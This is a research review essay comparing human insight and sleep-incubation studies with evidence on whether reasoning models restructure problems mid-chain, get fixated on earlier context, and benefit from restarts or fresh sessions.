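The registered predictions that N1 would beat both waking rest and N2 failed. The advantage of N2 over staying awake came from a later, exploratory comparison, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after the usual correction for three pairwise comparisons. N2 and N1 did not differ significantly by the same test. The researchers did not assign participants to sleep stages, so people who fall asleep easily in a laboratory chair may differ from those who don't in some way that also affects their performance on the task. A continuous measure of sleep depth from the brain recordings predicted discovery better than the stages did. That fits the idea that deeper sleep helps, though this analysis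 was also exploratory.

Other studies link the benefit to slow-wave or REM sleep. The tasks differ, so all of these findings could be right, but the results would also vary like this if sleep had little effect and small samples made a different sleep stage look best each time.

### Replaying a puzzle to a sleeper

Comparing sleepers with people who stay awake does not separate the effects of rest, time of day and forgetting. Targeted memory reactivation avoids this problem. The experimenter links a sound or smell to something the person has learned, then presents it again during sleep to prompt the brain to replay that memory.

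Sanders and colleagues used it on puzzles chosen because the first reading misleads or the solution combines knowledge in an unusual way. Each puzzle had its own 15-second sound, unrelated to the answer. Participants had two minutes per puzzle and continued until they had failed to solve six, then learned which sound belonged to which puzzle. At home, when a forehead sensor detected slow-wave sleep, a laptop quietly played the sounds for three of the six. Neither the participant nor the experimenter knew which three. In the morning, participants had four minutes to try each puzzle again. They went through the whole procedure on two nights.

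The 57 people included in the analysis solved 31.7% of the puzzles whose sounds had played while they slept and 20.5% of the others (p = 0.002). The researchers had planned this as their main comparison and set the sample size in advance. Because each person slept on both kinds of puzzle, general benefits such as rest cannot explain the difference.

Everyone slept, so the result does not show that sleep beats a waking break. It also doesn't show that the sounds raised the total number of solutions. They might have drawn replay away from the other three puzzles, and with no silent night for comparison, we can't tell whether the 20.5% would otherwise have been higher.

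Targeted memory reactivation seems to depend on sleep. Hoffman, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn’t work*, played sounds linked to Japanese words to people who were awake and playing Tetris. Memory for the words stayed the same or got worse. But replaying cues during sleep does not always help people solve problems. Beijamini, Valentin and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation*, found that sleep helped people solve a video-game problem and that replaying cues gave no further benefit.

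### Puzzles in dreams

Konkoly and colleagues, at Northwestern University like Sanders's team, played the sounds during REM sleep instead to test whether dreams help. They recruited 20 people, nearly all of whom often had lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows they are dreaming. On each of two nights, participants went to bed with four unsolved puzzles. The experimenters asked them to work on a puzzle if they heard its sound in a dream, and to signal this by sniffing twice. They then played the sounds for two of the four puzzles.

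As predicted, the sounds made people dream about the matching puzzles. The next morning, participants solved 30% of the cued puzzles and 22% of the rest, but the difference was not significant. With 20 people, the study was too small to distinguish a weaker version of the earlier effect from no effect.

Other comparisons gave more striking results. Participants solved 42% of the puzzles that had entered their dreams and 17% of those that had not. The researchers had predicted this link, but they couldn't assign dreams at random, and people may dream more about the puzzles that already interest them. After seeing the data, the researchers also looked separately at the 12 people who had dreamed more about cued puzzles than uncued ones. These people solved 40% of their cued puzzles and 20% of the others. Selecting people by how they responded to the sounds removes much of the protection of random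 assignment, so this result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

Deliberate effort in dreams did not help, contrary to what Konkoly and colleagues predicted. Participants solved one of the nine puzzles that came up in lucid dreams and six of the thirteen that came up in ordinary dreams, though these numbers are tiny. One lucid dreamer asked a friend's family for help with a puzzle about a lever and watched the daughter get on a seesaw, but the dreamer never solved it. The researchers suggest that trying hard in a dream may lead people back to the approach that had already failed.

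### Seeing that two problems are alike

Sleep may also help people use what they already know. Someone who has read about an army that splits up and converges on a fortress from several roads has the idea needed for the tumour problem, but many people don't connect the two. In *Sleep promotes analogical transfer in problem solving*, Monaghan, Sio and colleagues (2015) gave people one set of problems and, after 12 hours with or without sleep, a second set with the same underlying structure. Sleep helped people apply solutions from the first set to the second.

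In a more recent study, some people napped after failing on the second set of problems. Dolan (2025) reports in the PsyPost news article *A short nap boosts problem-solving by strengthening hidden connections* that those who napped then solved more of the problems than those who stayed awake. They were better at noticing similarities between the two sets, but not at remembering the earlier problems. ScienceAlert reports that people with more REM sleep were more likely to succeed, but cautions that this does not establish cause and effect.

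### What sleep does to the problem

Sleep seems to change how well people work on a problem afterwards. The conflicting results give little support to the idea that people solve it in their sleep and wake up knowing the solution. In the digit task, people found the rule well into the second session. In the dot task, those who had slept did not find the rule significantly sooner than those who had stayed awake. Sanders and colleagues found that solutions came at about the same rate in each of the four minutes.

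Stronger memory explains part of the benefit of sleep. People who remembered more details of the cued puzzles also solved more of them. In a 2009 study, REM sleep helped with word puzzles only if people had come across the answers before the nap. Schönauer and colleagues conclude that sleep strengthens and spreads existing associations without restructuring the problem.

The transfer studies fit that conclusion less well, because noticing that two problems share a structure means representing them differently. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* tested people on a riddle before and after 90 minutes of REM sleep, non-REM sleep or wakefulness, and found that REM sleep favoured changes in how they associated the riddle's ideas. But a person can rearrange those associations without solving the riddle.

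Löwe and colleagues suggest a third possibility, partly inspired by their simulations of neural networks. Connections in the brain may weaken generally during sleep, which would loosen the old strategy and make it easier to notice another. This fits the dot task, in which people had to drop a strategy that worked, but it fits the replayed puzzles poorly. A puzzle's sound should bring back the failed attempts as well as the puzzle, so if sleep helped only by letting bad ideas fade, the cued puzzles should have stayed harder than the others.

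## Whether reasoning models restructure a problem midway

Many people who solved the matchstick puzzles came to see the equation differently partway through an attempt, without taking a break. A reasoning model could do the same within one chain of thought. The best-known sign that models do this is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek-AI published from R1-Zero in 2025, but it is weak evidence because the model then repeated its first step. Better evidence would show that the model's reading of the problem changed and that the change affected the answer.

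### What would count as restructuring

*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of restructuring in a rebus, a puzzle that encodes a word or phrase in a picture. The picture shows a large letter E with an M and an A inside it. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash first tried phrases that sound roughly like the letters read aloud, such as "man in the moon". Then it treated the position of the letters as part of the spelling, so that "MA in E" gave "Maine". It found the answer as soon as it read the picture this way.

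A model can write "wait" in its chain of thought without restructuring the problem. It may go on to repeat the same method or fix an arithmetic slip. It may also swap one familiar method for another, for instance by factoring $x^2 - 5x - 14 = 0$ after finding it awkward to complete the square. Such a mid-chain shift leaves the unknown, the permitted moves and the goal unchanged.

Other shifts come closer to restructuring. A model asked how many pairs of non-negative whole numbers $(x, y)$ add up to 20 may begin by treating this as a problem about permutations, then represent each pair as twenty stars in a row with one bar dividing them. The elements of the problem are now stars and a bar, and counting the pairs takes one step. The bar can go in 21 places, so there are 21 pairs.

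In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) gave human annotators the factoring and the stars as training examples and told them to count both as shifts. Their results therefore concern mid-chain shifts, a broader class than restructuring.

### Shifts in a million chains

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained three small models with the group-based method behind R1-Zero: versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. During training they saved a copy of each model every 50 steps. Each copy attempted every problem eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token.

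The smallest model worked on 500 maths problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one of them out. This produced 723,200 chains. The two larger models worked only on the maths problems and added another 320,000.

Cryptic crosswords are the most insight-like of these tasks, because the natural reading of a clue misleads the solver. The answer to "Shoe liner at home on fish" is INSOLE. "Shoe liner" is the definition, "at home" stands for IN, and "fish" stands for SOLE.

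To find shifts, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro searched each chain for phrases such as "hold on", "scratch that" or "I was wrong". When they found one, they had the language model GPT-4o judge whether the reasoning then changed course, and counted doubtful cases as no shift. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 test chains, but the annotators agreed with one another about what counted as a shift only about 70% of the time.

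d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserve the term "Aha moment" for something narrower. Take a problem $q$ and a saved copy $k$ of the model, and let $S = 1$ mean that a chain contains a shift. Three conditions have to hold:

1. Every earlier copy solved $q$ less often than a threshold $\delta_1$.
2. Every earlier copy shifted on $q$ less often than a threshold $\delta_2$.
3. At copy $k$, chains with a shift are right more often than chains in general, by more than $\delta_3$:

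$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, S = 1) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$$

For example, suppose earlier copies never solved a problem and never shifted on it. Copy $k$ makes eight attempts. Two contain a shift and are right, and the other six contain no shift and are wrong. Its accuracy is 25% overall and 100% on attempts with a shift, a gap of 75 points, so the event qualifies.

Such events are rare. In a conference poster, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report them in 0.45% of all pairs of problem and copy under the strictest thresholds and 2.80% under the loosest, for the smallest model at the highest temperature. The definition compares copies from different stages of training, so it picks out an ability that the model has just learned, whereas a person who solves a matchstick puzzle uses knowledge they already had. The second condition also rules out any problem on which earlier copies often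 changed approach, so a model that restructured regularly would hardly ever qualify.

A simple comparison of chains with and without a shift is more informative. Across all three trained models, 6.31% of chains contained a shift. For the smallest model, chains with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for chains without one.

| Model | Task | Chains with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
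|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Maths | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Maths | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Maths | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Maths | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Rush Hour explains much of the gap between 2.57% and 16.44%. About 83% of the smallest model's shifted chains came from those puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. On maths alone the gap is 18 points, partly because hard problems lead to more shifts. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro adjusted for differences between problems, the gap shrank to about 8 points.

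Even those 8 points don't show that shifting does harm. A model tends to change course when something has already gone wrong, so chains with a shift could fail more often even if shifting helps. To tell whether a shift helped, one would have to know how the same chain would have ended without it. The maths prompt also limited the model to 750 tokens, whereas R1-Zero had at least 32,768 for each attempt. A model that drops its method halfway through 750 tokens may have no room to finish the new one.

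Crosswords were the exception. The smallest model was right about twice as often with a shift as without one, but after adjustment for differences between clues, the advantage was about 3 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The advantage also depended on temperature. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, 37% of chains with a shift were right, compared with 8% of those without. At the highest temperature, the figures were 7% and 12%. Only about a thousand crossword chains contained a shift, and they came from 130 clues, so a few clues could account for these differences.

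A further complication is that the crossword prompt included an instruction to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, along with an example using the INSOLE clue. Some of the crossword shifts therefore happened because the model was following instructions.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tested two larger models that they had not trained, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and neither showed an advantage on crosswords. Added up over all temperatures, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 35 of its 73 shifted crossword chains (48%) and in about 75% of the others. For GPT-4o the figures were 42% and 70%. These models found most of the clues easy, so their few shifts probably came on the hardest ones.

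Their evidence on DeepSeek-R1 also has problems. They report shifts in at most 0.25% of its maths chains in one place and in 4.70% to 5.17% in another. Shifts are a small minority either way, but the two ranges cannot describe the same data. DeepSeek-R1 also solved barely more than half of the maths problems, although R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the harder AIME. The token limit or the required answer format may have held it back, in which case the test shows little about how the model reasons without those constraints.

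### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tried to cause a change of course instead of waiting for one. After the model had answered, they queried it again with an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For the smallest model, accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points. The second answer corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. On crosswords the gain was 0.45 points, and on Rush Hour 0.01.

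A second attempt with an unchanged prompt would on average score the same as the first, so the added sentence evidently helped on maths. It contains no information about the problem, so the model was already capable of the improvement. Checking each step more closely would explain the gain as well as a new representation would, and the small effect on crosswords, where a new reading matters most, favours closer checking. But the crossword prompt already included the same sentence, so repeating it may have added little.

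The gain also did not carry over to every model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 improved by 5.97 points on a subset of the maths problems, while Llama 3.1 got worse by 4.19 points.

The sentence might help most when a model is unsure. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which depends on the probability $p_t(v)$ that the model gives to each possible token $v$ at step $t$:

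$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. For the smallest model on maths, an increase of one standard deviation in a chain's average entropy more than doubled the odds that the second answer was right, and this held for three different wordings of the cue. The relationship disappeared in the larger Qwen model and reversed in Llama.

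Unprompted shifts did not show this pattern. On maths, they were less common in uncertain chains. Chains with these shifts were also less accurate than chains without them, by 7 points among the most uncertain fifth of chains and 23 points among the rest.

### Better readings that models drop

Maths may be a poor place to look for restructuring. In a pilot with ten models and twelve problems per task, Guo and colleagues looked for substantive changes, where something prompted the model to revise its answer, its use of the evidence or the fit between them. They found 63 such changes in 120 chains on rebus puzzles, 38 in 119 on AIME problems and 3 in 120 on MATH-500, which d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also used. A low rate of shifts on MATH-500 would be expected if its problems rarely call for a new reading.

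Guo and colleagues then gave eleven models 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. The models solved between 14.2% (MiniMax M3) and 57.2% (Qwen 3.8 Max) of them. MiniMax M3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ran with their reasoning modes off, so their scores don't reflect long reasoning, and their chains are the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt told them to include in their answers.

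Guo and colleagues scored the model's position at each stage of a reasoning chain on three measures, each between 0 and 1: whether the preferred answer is right ($q_A$), how much of the needed evidence the model has used ($q_E$), and how well the answer fits that evidence ($q_V$).

$$Q = \frac{q_A + q_E + q_V}{3}$$

In the Maine puzzle, the early guesses scored 0 for the answer and 0.5 for each of the other two parts, so $Q$ was about 0.33. "Maine" scored 1 on all three.

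Models often reached a better position and then abandoned it. Doubao 2.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, found 1,084 better positions and lost 653 of them (60%), while GPT-5.5 lost only 3 of 39. Models also failed to resolve conflicts they had noticed. Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the chains in which it explicitly noted a conflict between its answer and the evidence contained no later change that improved its position.

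This isn't necessarily stubbornness. The scorers had the correct answer and the model did not, so the model may have been unable to tell that a position they scored higher was better. Noticing a conflict also doesn't supply a new idea. A person can see that III = III + III is false and still spend five minutes without moving the right stick.

Changes during reasoning did improve answers overall. Guo and colleagues compared the first answer a model clearly preferred with its final answer in the same chain, which avoids the weakness of comparing chains that shifted with chains that didn't. All eleven models ended with more right answers than they began with, although for seven of them the gain could have been due to chance. Qwen 3.8 Max did best, correcting 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changing 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Of the 23 corrections, 22 came with a change that improved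 its position and that it then kept.

AI models did most of the scoring of the chains, which is a source of error. Two of them independently scored 50 chains and agreed 90% of the time on whether a chain contained a substantive change, but they agreed less on the individual events. Against human judgements of 110 chains, the full scoring method found useful revisions with an F1 score of 80%, a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms. Searching for phrases of reflection such as "wait" scored 65%, so it is a rough but still useful guide to real revisions.

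To test what the models were missing, Guo and colleagues also gave three models 100 of the puzzles, first as the picture alone, then as the picture with a description of its contents, and then as the same description with a hint about the kind of mechanism involved. One description is of a large Chinese character for "step", with a yellow star at its lower right that trails curved lines. The matching hint is to turn the text, objects and actions into parts of an idiom.

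| Model | Picture alone | With description | With description and mechanism hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 47% | 61% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 53% |

The description raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and adding the hint then changed it by −2 to +5 points. The most direct interpretation is that these models, which again ran with their reasoning modes off, failed more often at recognizing what was in the picture than at finding the right kind of reading. But a description is also a hint, because its writer chooses what to mention. Mentioning the star and its trail suggests that they matter, much as the flickering skin drew people's attention in the tumour problem. The hint itself was general, and no model received it without the description, so the experiment doesn't show how much the hint would have helped alone.

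In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues removed models' earlier reasoning and found that the models were less likely to keep a wrong answer. This suggests that the text a model has already written is part of the obstacle.

### Riddles and answers that models reject

Rebus puzzles test visual perception as well as insight, whereas riddles need only words. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces NazoNazo, a test built from 201 Japanese children's riddles. A familiar Japanese riddle of this type asks which *pan* (bread) nobody can eat, and the answer is a frying pan. Others depend on reading numbers as sounds or on taking a written character apart, which is close to the chunk decomposition that the XI puzzle requires.

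On 120 of the riddles, 126 people answered 20 each and got 52.9% right on average. Their scores clustered at the extremes, so few people scored near the average. The models, released between 2023 and 2025, had one attempt at each riddle and could not search the web. Models without a reasoning mode averaged 7.6%, and reasoning models averaged 17.6%. GPT-5, the newest and best of them, scored within the margin of error of the human average (46.6% to 59.2%).

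The average of 17.6% therefore describes an older generation of reasoning models. NazoNazo's comparison stops at GPT-5 and doesn't show which difference from earlier models produced the improvement. Longer reasoning alone is a weak explanation, since reasoning models had already been on sale for about a year. When Mizumoto and colleagues added worked examples with reasoning to the prompt, all four models they tested improved, two of them significantly, so part of the shortfall came from lacking a suitable approach to such riddles.

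Mizumoto and colleagues also looked for what they call verification failures, in which the right answer appears in the chain of thought but the model gives a different final answer.

| Model | Correct | Right answer in the chain, wrong final answer | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72 of 194 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025 update) | 42 of 199 | 48 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61 of 201 | 35 | 25% |
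| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 29 of 201 | 9 | 5% |

Grok 4 would have scored 62% instead of 37% if it had settled on the right answer every time it wrote that answer down. Producing the right reading and choosing it are therefore separate difficulties for these models, as they were for Doubao on the rebus puzzles.

The 62% figure is an upper limit on what better judgement could achieve, because a model that lists twenty candidates will sometimes include the right one by luck. Mizumoto and colleagues counted a failure whenever an accepted answer appeared word for word in the chain. They consider their counts conservative, since a model may reach the right idea in other words. But the method can also overcount, because a short, common word may appear in a chain without the model proposing it as the answer. Differences between models are also hard to interpret, because Gemini wrote 94% of its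 chains in English and the search may have missed some Japanese answers as a result.

The chains also contained the opposite error, in which a model confidently settled on a wrong reinterpretation. Mizumoto and colleagues compare this with the false insights that Danek and Wiley found in people watching magic tricks. Without a checker, both people and models can accept a new reading that seems to make sense of everything but is wrong.

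### Puzzles a model may have seen before

As with the matchstick equation, these puzzles and their answers may have been in a model's training data, so a high score does not necessarily show that the model can restructure a problem.

Mizumoto and colleagues argue that memory does not explain their results. Such riddles are widespread online, so models that relied on remembered ones should have scored far higher. A model that remembered an answer should also recognise it, but the models they tested often wrote the right answer and passed over it. This argument is good for the models with low scores but weaker for GPT-5, the one model whose score needs explaining, because a newer model is more likely to have been trained on the riddles. The riddles came from a public website, although the answers were on separate pages.

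To guard against this, Mizumoto and colleagues propose keeping 159 of the riddles private and writing new ones after each model's training ends. A good score on the new riddles would be much stronger evidence. The rebus puzzles have the same weakness because Guo and colleagues took them from public websites and earlier studies, and they acknowledge that correct answers alone cannot show whether a model had seen a puzzle before. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro generated their own crossword clues and Rush Hour boards, so a model could not have memorised those, but the public maths problems may well have been in its training data.

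Memory could also hurt a model's performance. Given a slightly altered version of a famous puzzle, a model that recognises the puzzle may give the original answer, much as a student applies the rules of school arithmetic to matchstick puzzles. Scoring familiar puzzles and altered versions separately would reveal this fixation.

### Whether the reflective text does any work

Even when a chain of thought shows a clear change in how the problem is read, the text may not have produced the answer. Researchers can test this by altering or cutting part of the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiachen Zhao and others that separates "true" thinking steps from "decorative" ones. The study found that some steps that seem to check or revise an answer have little effect on it.

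Mizumoto and colleagues give a counterargument. If a model wrote its chain only to justify an answer it had already chosen, we wouldn't expect the chain to include the right answer and the model to then give a wrong one. Such verification failures therefore suggest that the chain records some real exploration. This is evidence against the extreme view that the whole chain is decorative, but it doesn't identify which steps mattered.

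The largest comparison of human and machine reasoning text also gives reason not to take apparent restructuring at face value. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4.1 to look for 28 elements of reasoning in 192,212 chains from 18 models, including "representational restructuring", which they define as reformulating a problem for new insight. On a scale from 0 to 2, adjusted for length, restructuring averaged 0.47 in recordings of people thinking aloud on 30 problems and 0.74 in models' chains on the same problems.

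These scores probably reflect how fully people and models put their reasoning into words more than how often they changed their representation of the problem, so they may not show that models restructure more than people do. The models scored higher on 25 of the 28 elements, even after the adjustment for length. People who think aloud leave out steps they do automatically, while the models wrote nearly everything down. The problems were also ordinary, such as working out why a friend takes two days to answer texts, so few required anyone to abandon a misleading first interpretation.

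Li and colleagues also found that reflection was associated with success on these problems. Backtracking scored 0.34 in the models' correct chains and 0.13 in their wrong ones, and checking individual steps scored 0.79 and 0.21 respectively. On maths, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found the reverse. In the larger collection of chains, backtracking was associated with failure on problems that have a fixed procedure. Whether a change of course is a good sign therefore seems to depend on the problem.

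The order of the steps also mattered. Models most often started building a solution immediately, while successful chains tended to begin by picking out the relevant features. When Li and colleagues put written instructions based on the successful patterns before the problem, the strongest third of the models improved by 9.7 points on open-ended problems. The weakest third improved by less than a point on those problems and got worse overall. This suggests that capable models can represent a problem more carefully than they usually do. The evidence is less reliable than a maths score, though, because GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers against reference answers that another model had written.

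Li and colleagues also found that people's reasoning became noticeably less coherent when they were heading for a wrong answer. The models' chains stayed almost as coherent when they were wrong as when they were right, so a reader is unlikely to spot the failure from the style.

A model could also change how it represents a problem without putting the change into words, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro acknowledge that their method would miss this. Psychologists face the same difficulty with people, and the Chicago researchers got around it by recording students' eye movements. The equivalent for a model would be to track its internal activity, find when that activity begins to favour the new reading, and compare this with when the change appears in the text. None of these four studies did this. The closest was the entropy measurement, which shows how uncertain a model is about its next word but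 not how it represents the problem.

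## Fresh starts, parallel attempts and strategy search in models

On problems with one hidden answer, breaks seem to help people mainly by freeing them from a misleading idea. A restart can help a model in the same way only if something in its earlier work was holding it back. Models get stuck partly because of text in their context, which a restart deletes, but also partly because of habits from training, which remain.

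### Fixation from training and from context

*Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses "cognitive inertia" to cover both overthinking, where a model keeps checking an answer long after reaching it, and reasoning rigidity, where it returns to a familiar version of a problem despite the instructions. In the paper's example of rigidity, Alice knows that a single red card is about to appear and has to guess its colour. She will guess right, but the model reasons about a pack of 52 cards.

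Lee and colleagues tested three small reasoning models on famous puzzles, altered so that the usual solution no longer works. The models solved 28%, 40% and 73% of them. Without scores for the original puzzles, it is unclear how many of the failures came from rigidity.

In psychology, a mental set is the tendency to keep using a method that worked before when a quicker one is available. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tested models for this in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, using sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. If the models formed a mental set, seeing examples without such a shortcut should have made them worse at these sums, but in five of six comparisons it didn't. Haq and colleagues still interpret the three steps in the models' written reasoning as a mental set, but the models also took three steps without the earlier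 examples. With six problems per condition and models from 2024, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

The evidence for fixation on earlier text is much stronger. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the earlier turns of conversations with ten models, either as the user's suggestions or as the model's own replies, and left them uncorrected. Three commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost an average of 37% of their accuracy on spatial maths problems when the mistakes appeared as their own and 39% when they appeared as the user's. Three small models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one planted mistake and 24% to 62% after five.

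On multiple-choice science questions, the planted answer was a wrong option picked at random, so the models had no particular tendency to choose it. If they had ignored it, about a third of their wrong answers would have matched it by chance. Across models, it made up 45% to 87% of the wrong answers after two planted turns, and this rose to 75% to 99% after ten.

Even a correct example can narrow what a model tries. Nam and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 to solve one programming problem 50 times, and it wrote 13 different programs. After five turns that showed a working solution, it wrote the same program all 50 times. The effect was smaller in other models. Programs counted as different if their text differed at all.

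These conversations repeat the same question and answer without objection, so a model might reasonably treat the answer as accepted. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) removed that ambiguity by studying agents, which are models that act by calling programs. When a call fails, the surrounding software usually adds the call and its error message to the transcript. Gumaan gave six small models the same faulty calls, such as one with a missing argument. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the error message. The largest model has 1.7 billion weights, and larger models in the same family showed a weaker effect, so the size of the effect in leading agents could be very different.

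### Why earlier text pulls a model back

Gumaan separated the effect of having the failed call in view from the effect of learning that it failed. The method replaces the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. If $P_{\text{before}}$, $P_{\text{neutral}}$ and $P_{\text{error}}$ are the probabilities of writing the same call before the attempt, after the neutral reply and after the error message, then

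$$\log\frac{P_{\text{error}}}{P_{\text{before}}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{neutral}}}{P_{\text{before}}} + \log\frac{P_{\text{error}}}{P_{\text{neutral}}}$$

The middle term, the effect of the call's text, accounts for 83% of the rise. The last term is the effect of the error message, which slightly raised the probability of repeating an office-software call and slightly lowered the probability of repeating a faulty program. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls had a measurable effect on the probability. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the rise.

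The likely mechanism is the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a transcript contains "the sum is 147", an induction head favours 147 the next time the model writes "the sum is". In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern when Qwen3-14B answered maths questions with its previous answers in view, whether those answers were right or wrong. They looked at which earlier tokens the model drew on but did not disable the heads to see whether the copying stopped.

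*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with human fixation, in which recalling some ideas makes related ones harder to reach. The outcomes are similar, but the processes may differ. In people, the related ideas themselves seem to become less accessible, whereas in a model, copying makes the old wording more likely, and the alternatives become less likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

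### Deleting the failed reasoning

If earlier text is the obstacle, deleting it should help. Guo and colleagues tested this on their rebus puzzles. They found the first point at which a model had settled on an answer and then identified a conflict between that answer and the picture. The model continued from there either with or without its earlier reasoning. In both cases it had the picture, the task and a standard note describing the evidence and the conflict.

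| | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers kept | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Right answers spoiled | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

With the reasoning removed, Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answers 31.7 percentage points less often, and Qwen 3.8 Max 38.6 points less often. The share of wrong answers corrected rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% for Plus and from 11.4% to 15.9% for Max, and neither gain was statistically significant. A model that gave up its wrong answer usually replaced it with another wrong one.

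The models also lost some right answers after the reset. Across both kinds of puzzle, Qwen 3.7 Plus got 27 out of 82 right when it kept its earlier reasoning and 29 when it didn't. Qwen 3.8 Max got 32 out of 75 right when it kept its reasoning and 29 when it didn't. The earlier reasoning was keeping the models stuck, but removing it did not give them the right reading of the picture. Ormerod and MacGregor pointed out the same gap in representational change theory.

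Deleting failed attempts from the transcript can even make repetition worse. Gumaan tested a model with half a billion weights on 24 simulated office tasks. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the software deleted each failure, 80% were. The model always picked its most likely next token, so the same text led it to the same call. Repeats fell to 16% when a short note replaced the failed call, and to 8% when the software blocked the model from writing that call again. Neither change improved the share of tasks solved, which was 42% with the usual transcript.

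Most systems choose tokens with some randomness, so their restarts can differ. But Gumaan's result suggests that returning to the same starting point is not enough. Similarly, in Seabrook and Dienes's anagram experiment, a seven-minute break had no detectable benefit unless the context was more helpful when students returned.

### A fresh session as a break

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a related habit of people who work with models: asking for a review in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 had to find five planted errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. In some reviews it could see the history of how the text was produced, and in others it worked in a new session that contained only the finished text.

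Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly lower than the fresh-session reviews. The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single review too, but Song withdrew that claim after a check of the records led to the exclusion of one run. The fresh reviews were also in English and the others in Korean, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of session history. The results modestly support doing a second review in a new session.

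Song calls it a "category error" to describe this as incubation. A new session has no memory of the old one, whether a second or a year has passed, so nothing rests or keeps working in between. Song argues that the new session helps only because it removes information that anchors the model's judgement. Song adds that if incubation were responsible, a delay within the same session should help, and cites the failure of the second same-session review as evidence against this. But that review followed without a delay, so it doesn't test the claim. A delay could not help anyway, because a model with the same weights and the same text is in the same state a year later.

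The argument counts against any comparison with rest or unconscious work, but not against the forgetting account of incubation, according to which a break, too, helps by removing misleading information. On this account, people need time because they cannot delete a memory at will.

People may forget the details of their failed attempts but keep some of the lessons, as Herbert Simon proposed, whereas a model loses both in a fresh session. Gumaan's short notes, which record the failure but not the wording of the call, come closer to what Simon described.

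### Separate attempts against a series

A user who wants several answers can request them separately or ask the model to answer again with its earlier answers in view. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 questions from the 2025 AIME and 167 programming problems, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. Separate attempts did better on both sets, even though a model should be able to learn from its earlier answers. Models that saw earlier answers did slightly better with only the latest one than with all of them.

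Gu and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap. One was that the separate attempts had benefited from a vote, or from a program that picked the best solution. Selecting answers from the series in the same way narrowed the gap on programming but did not close it. On maths, the gap persisted or widened even with a perfect checker that accepted any right answer, so the series contained a right answer less often than the separate attempts did.

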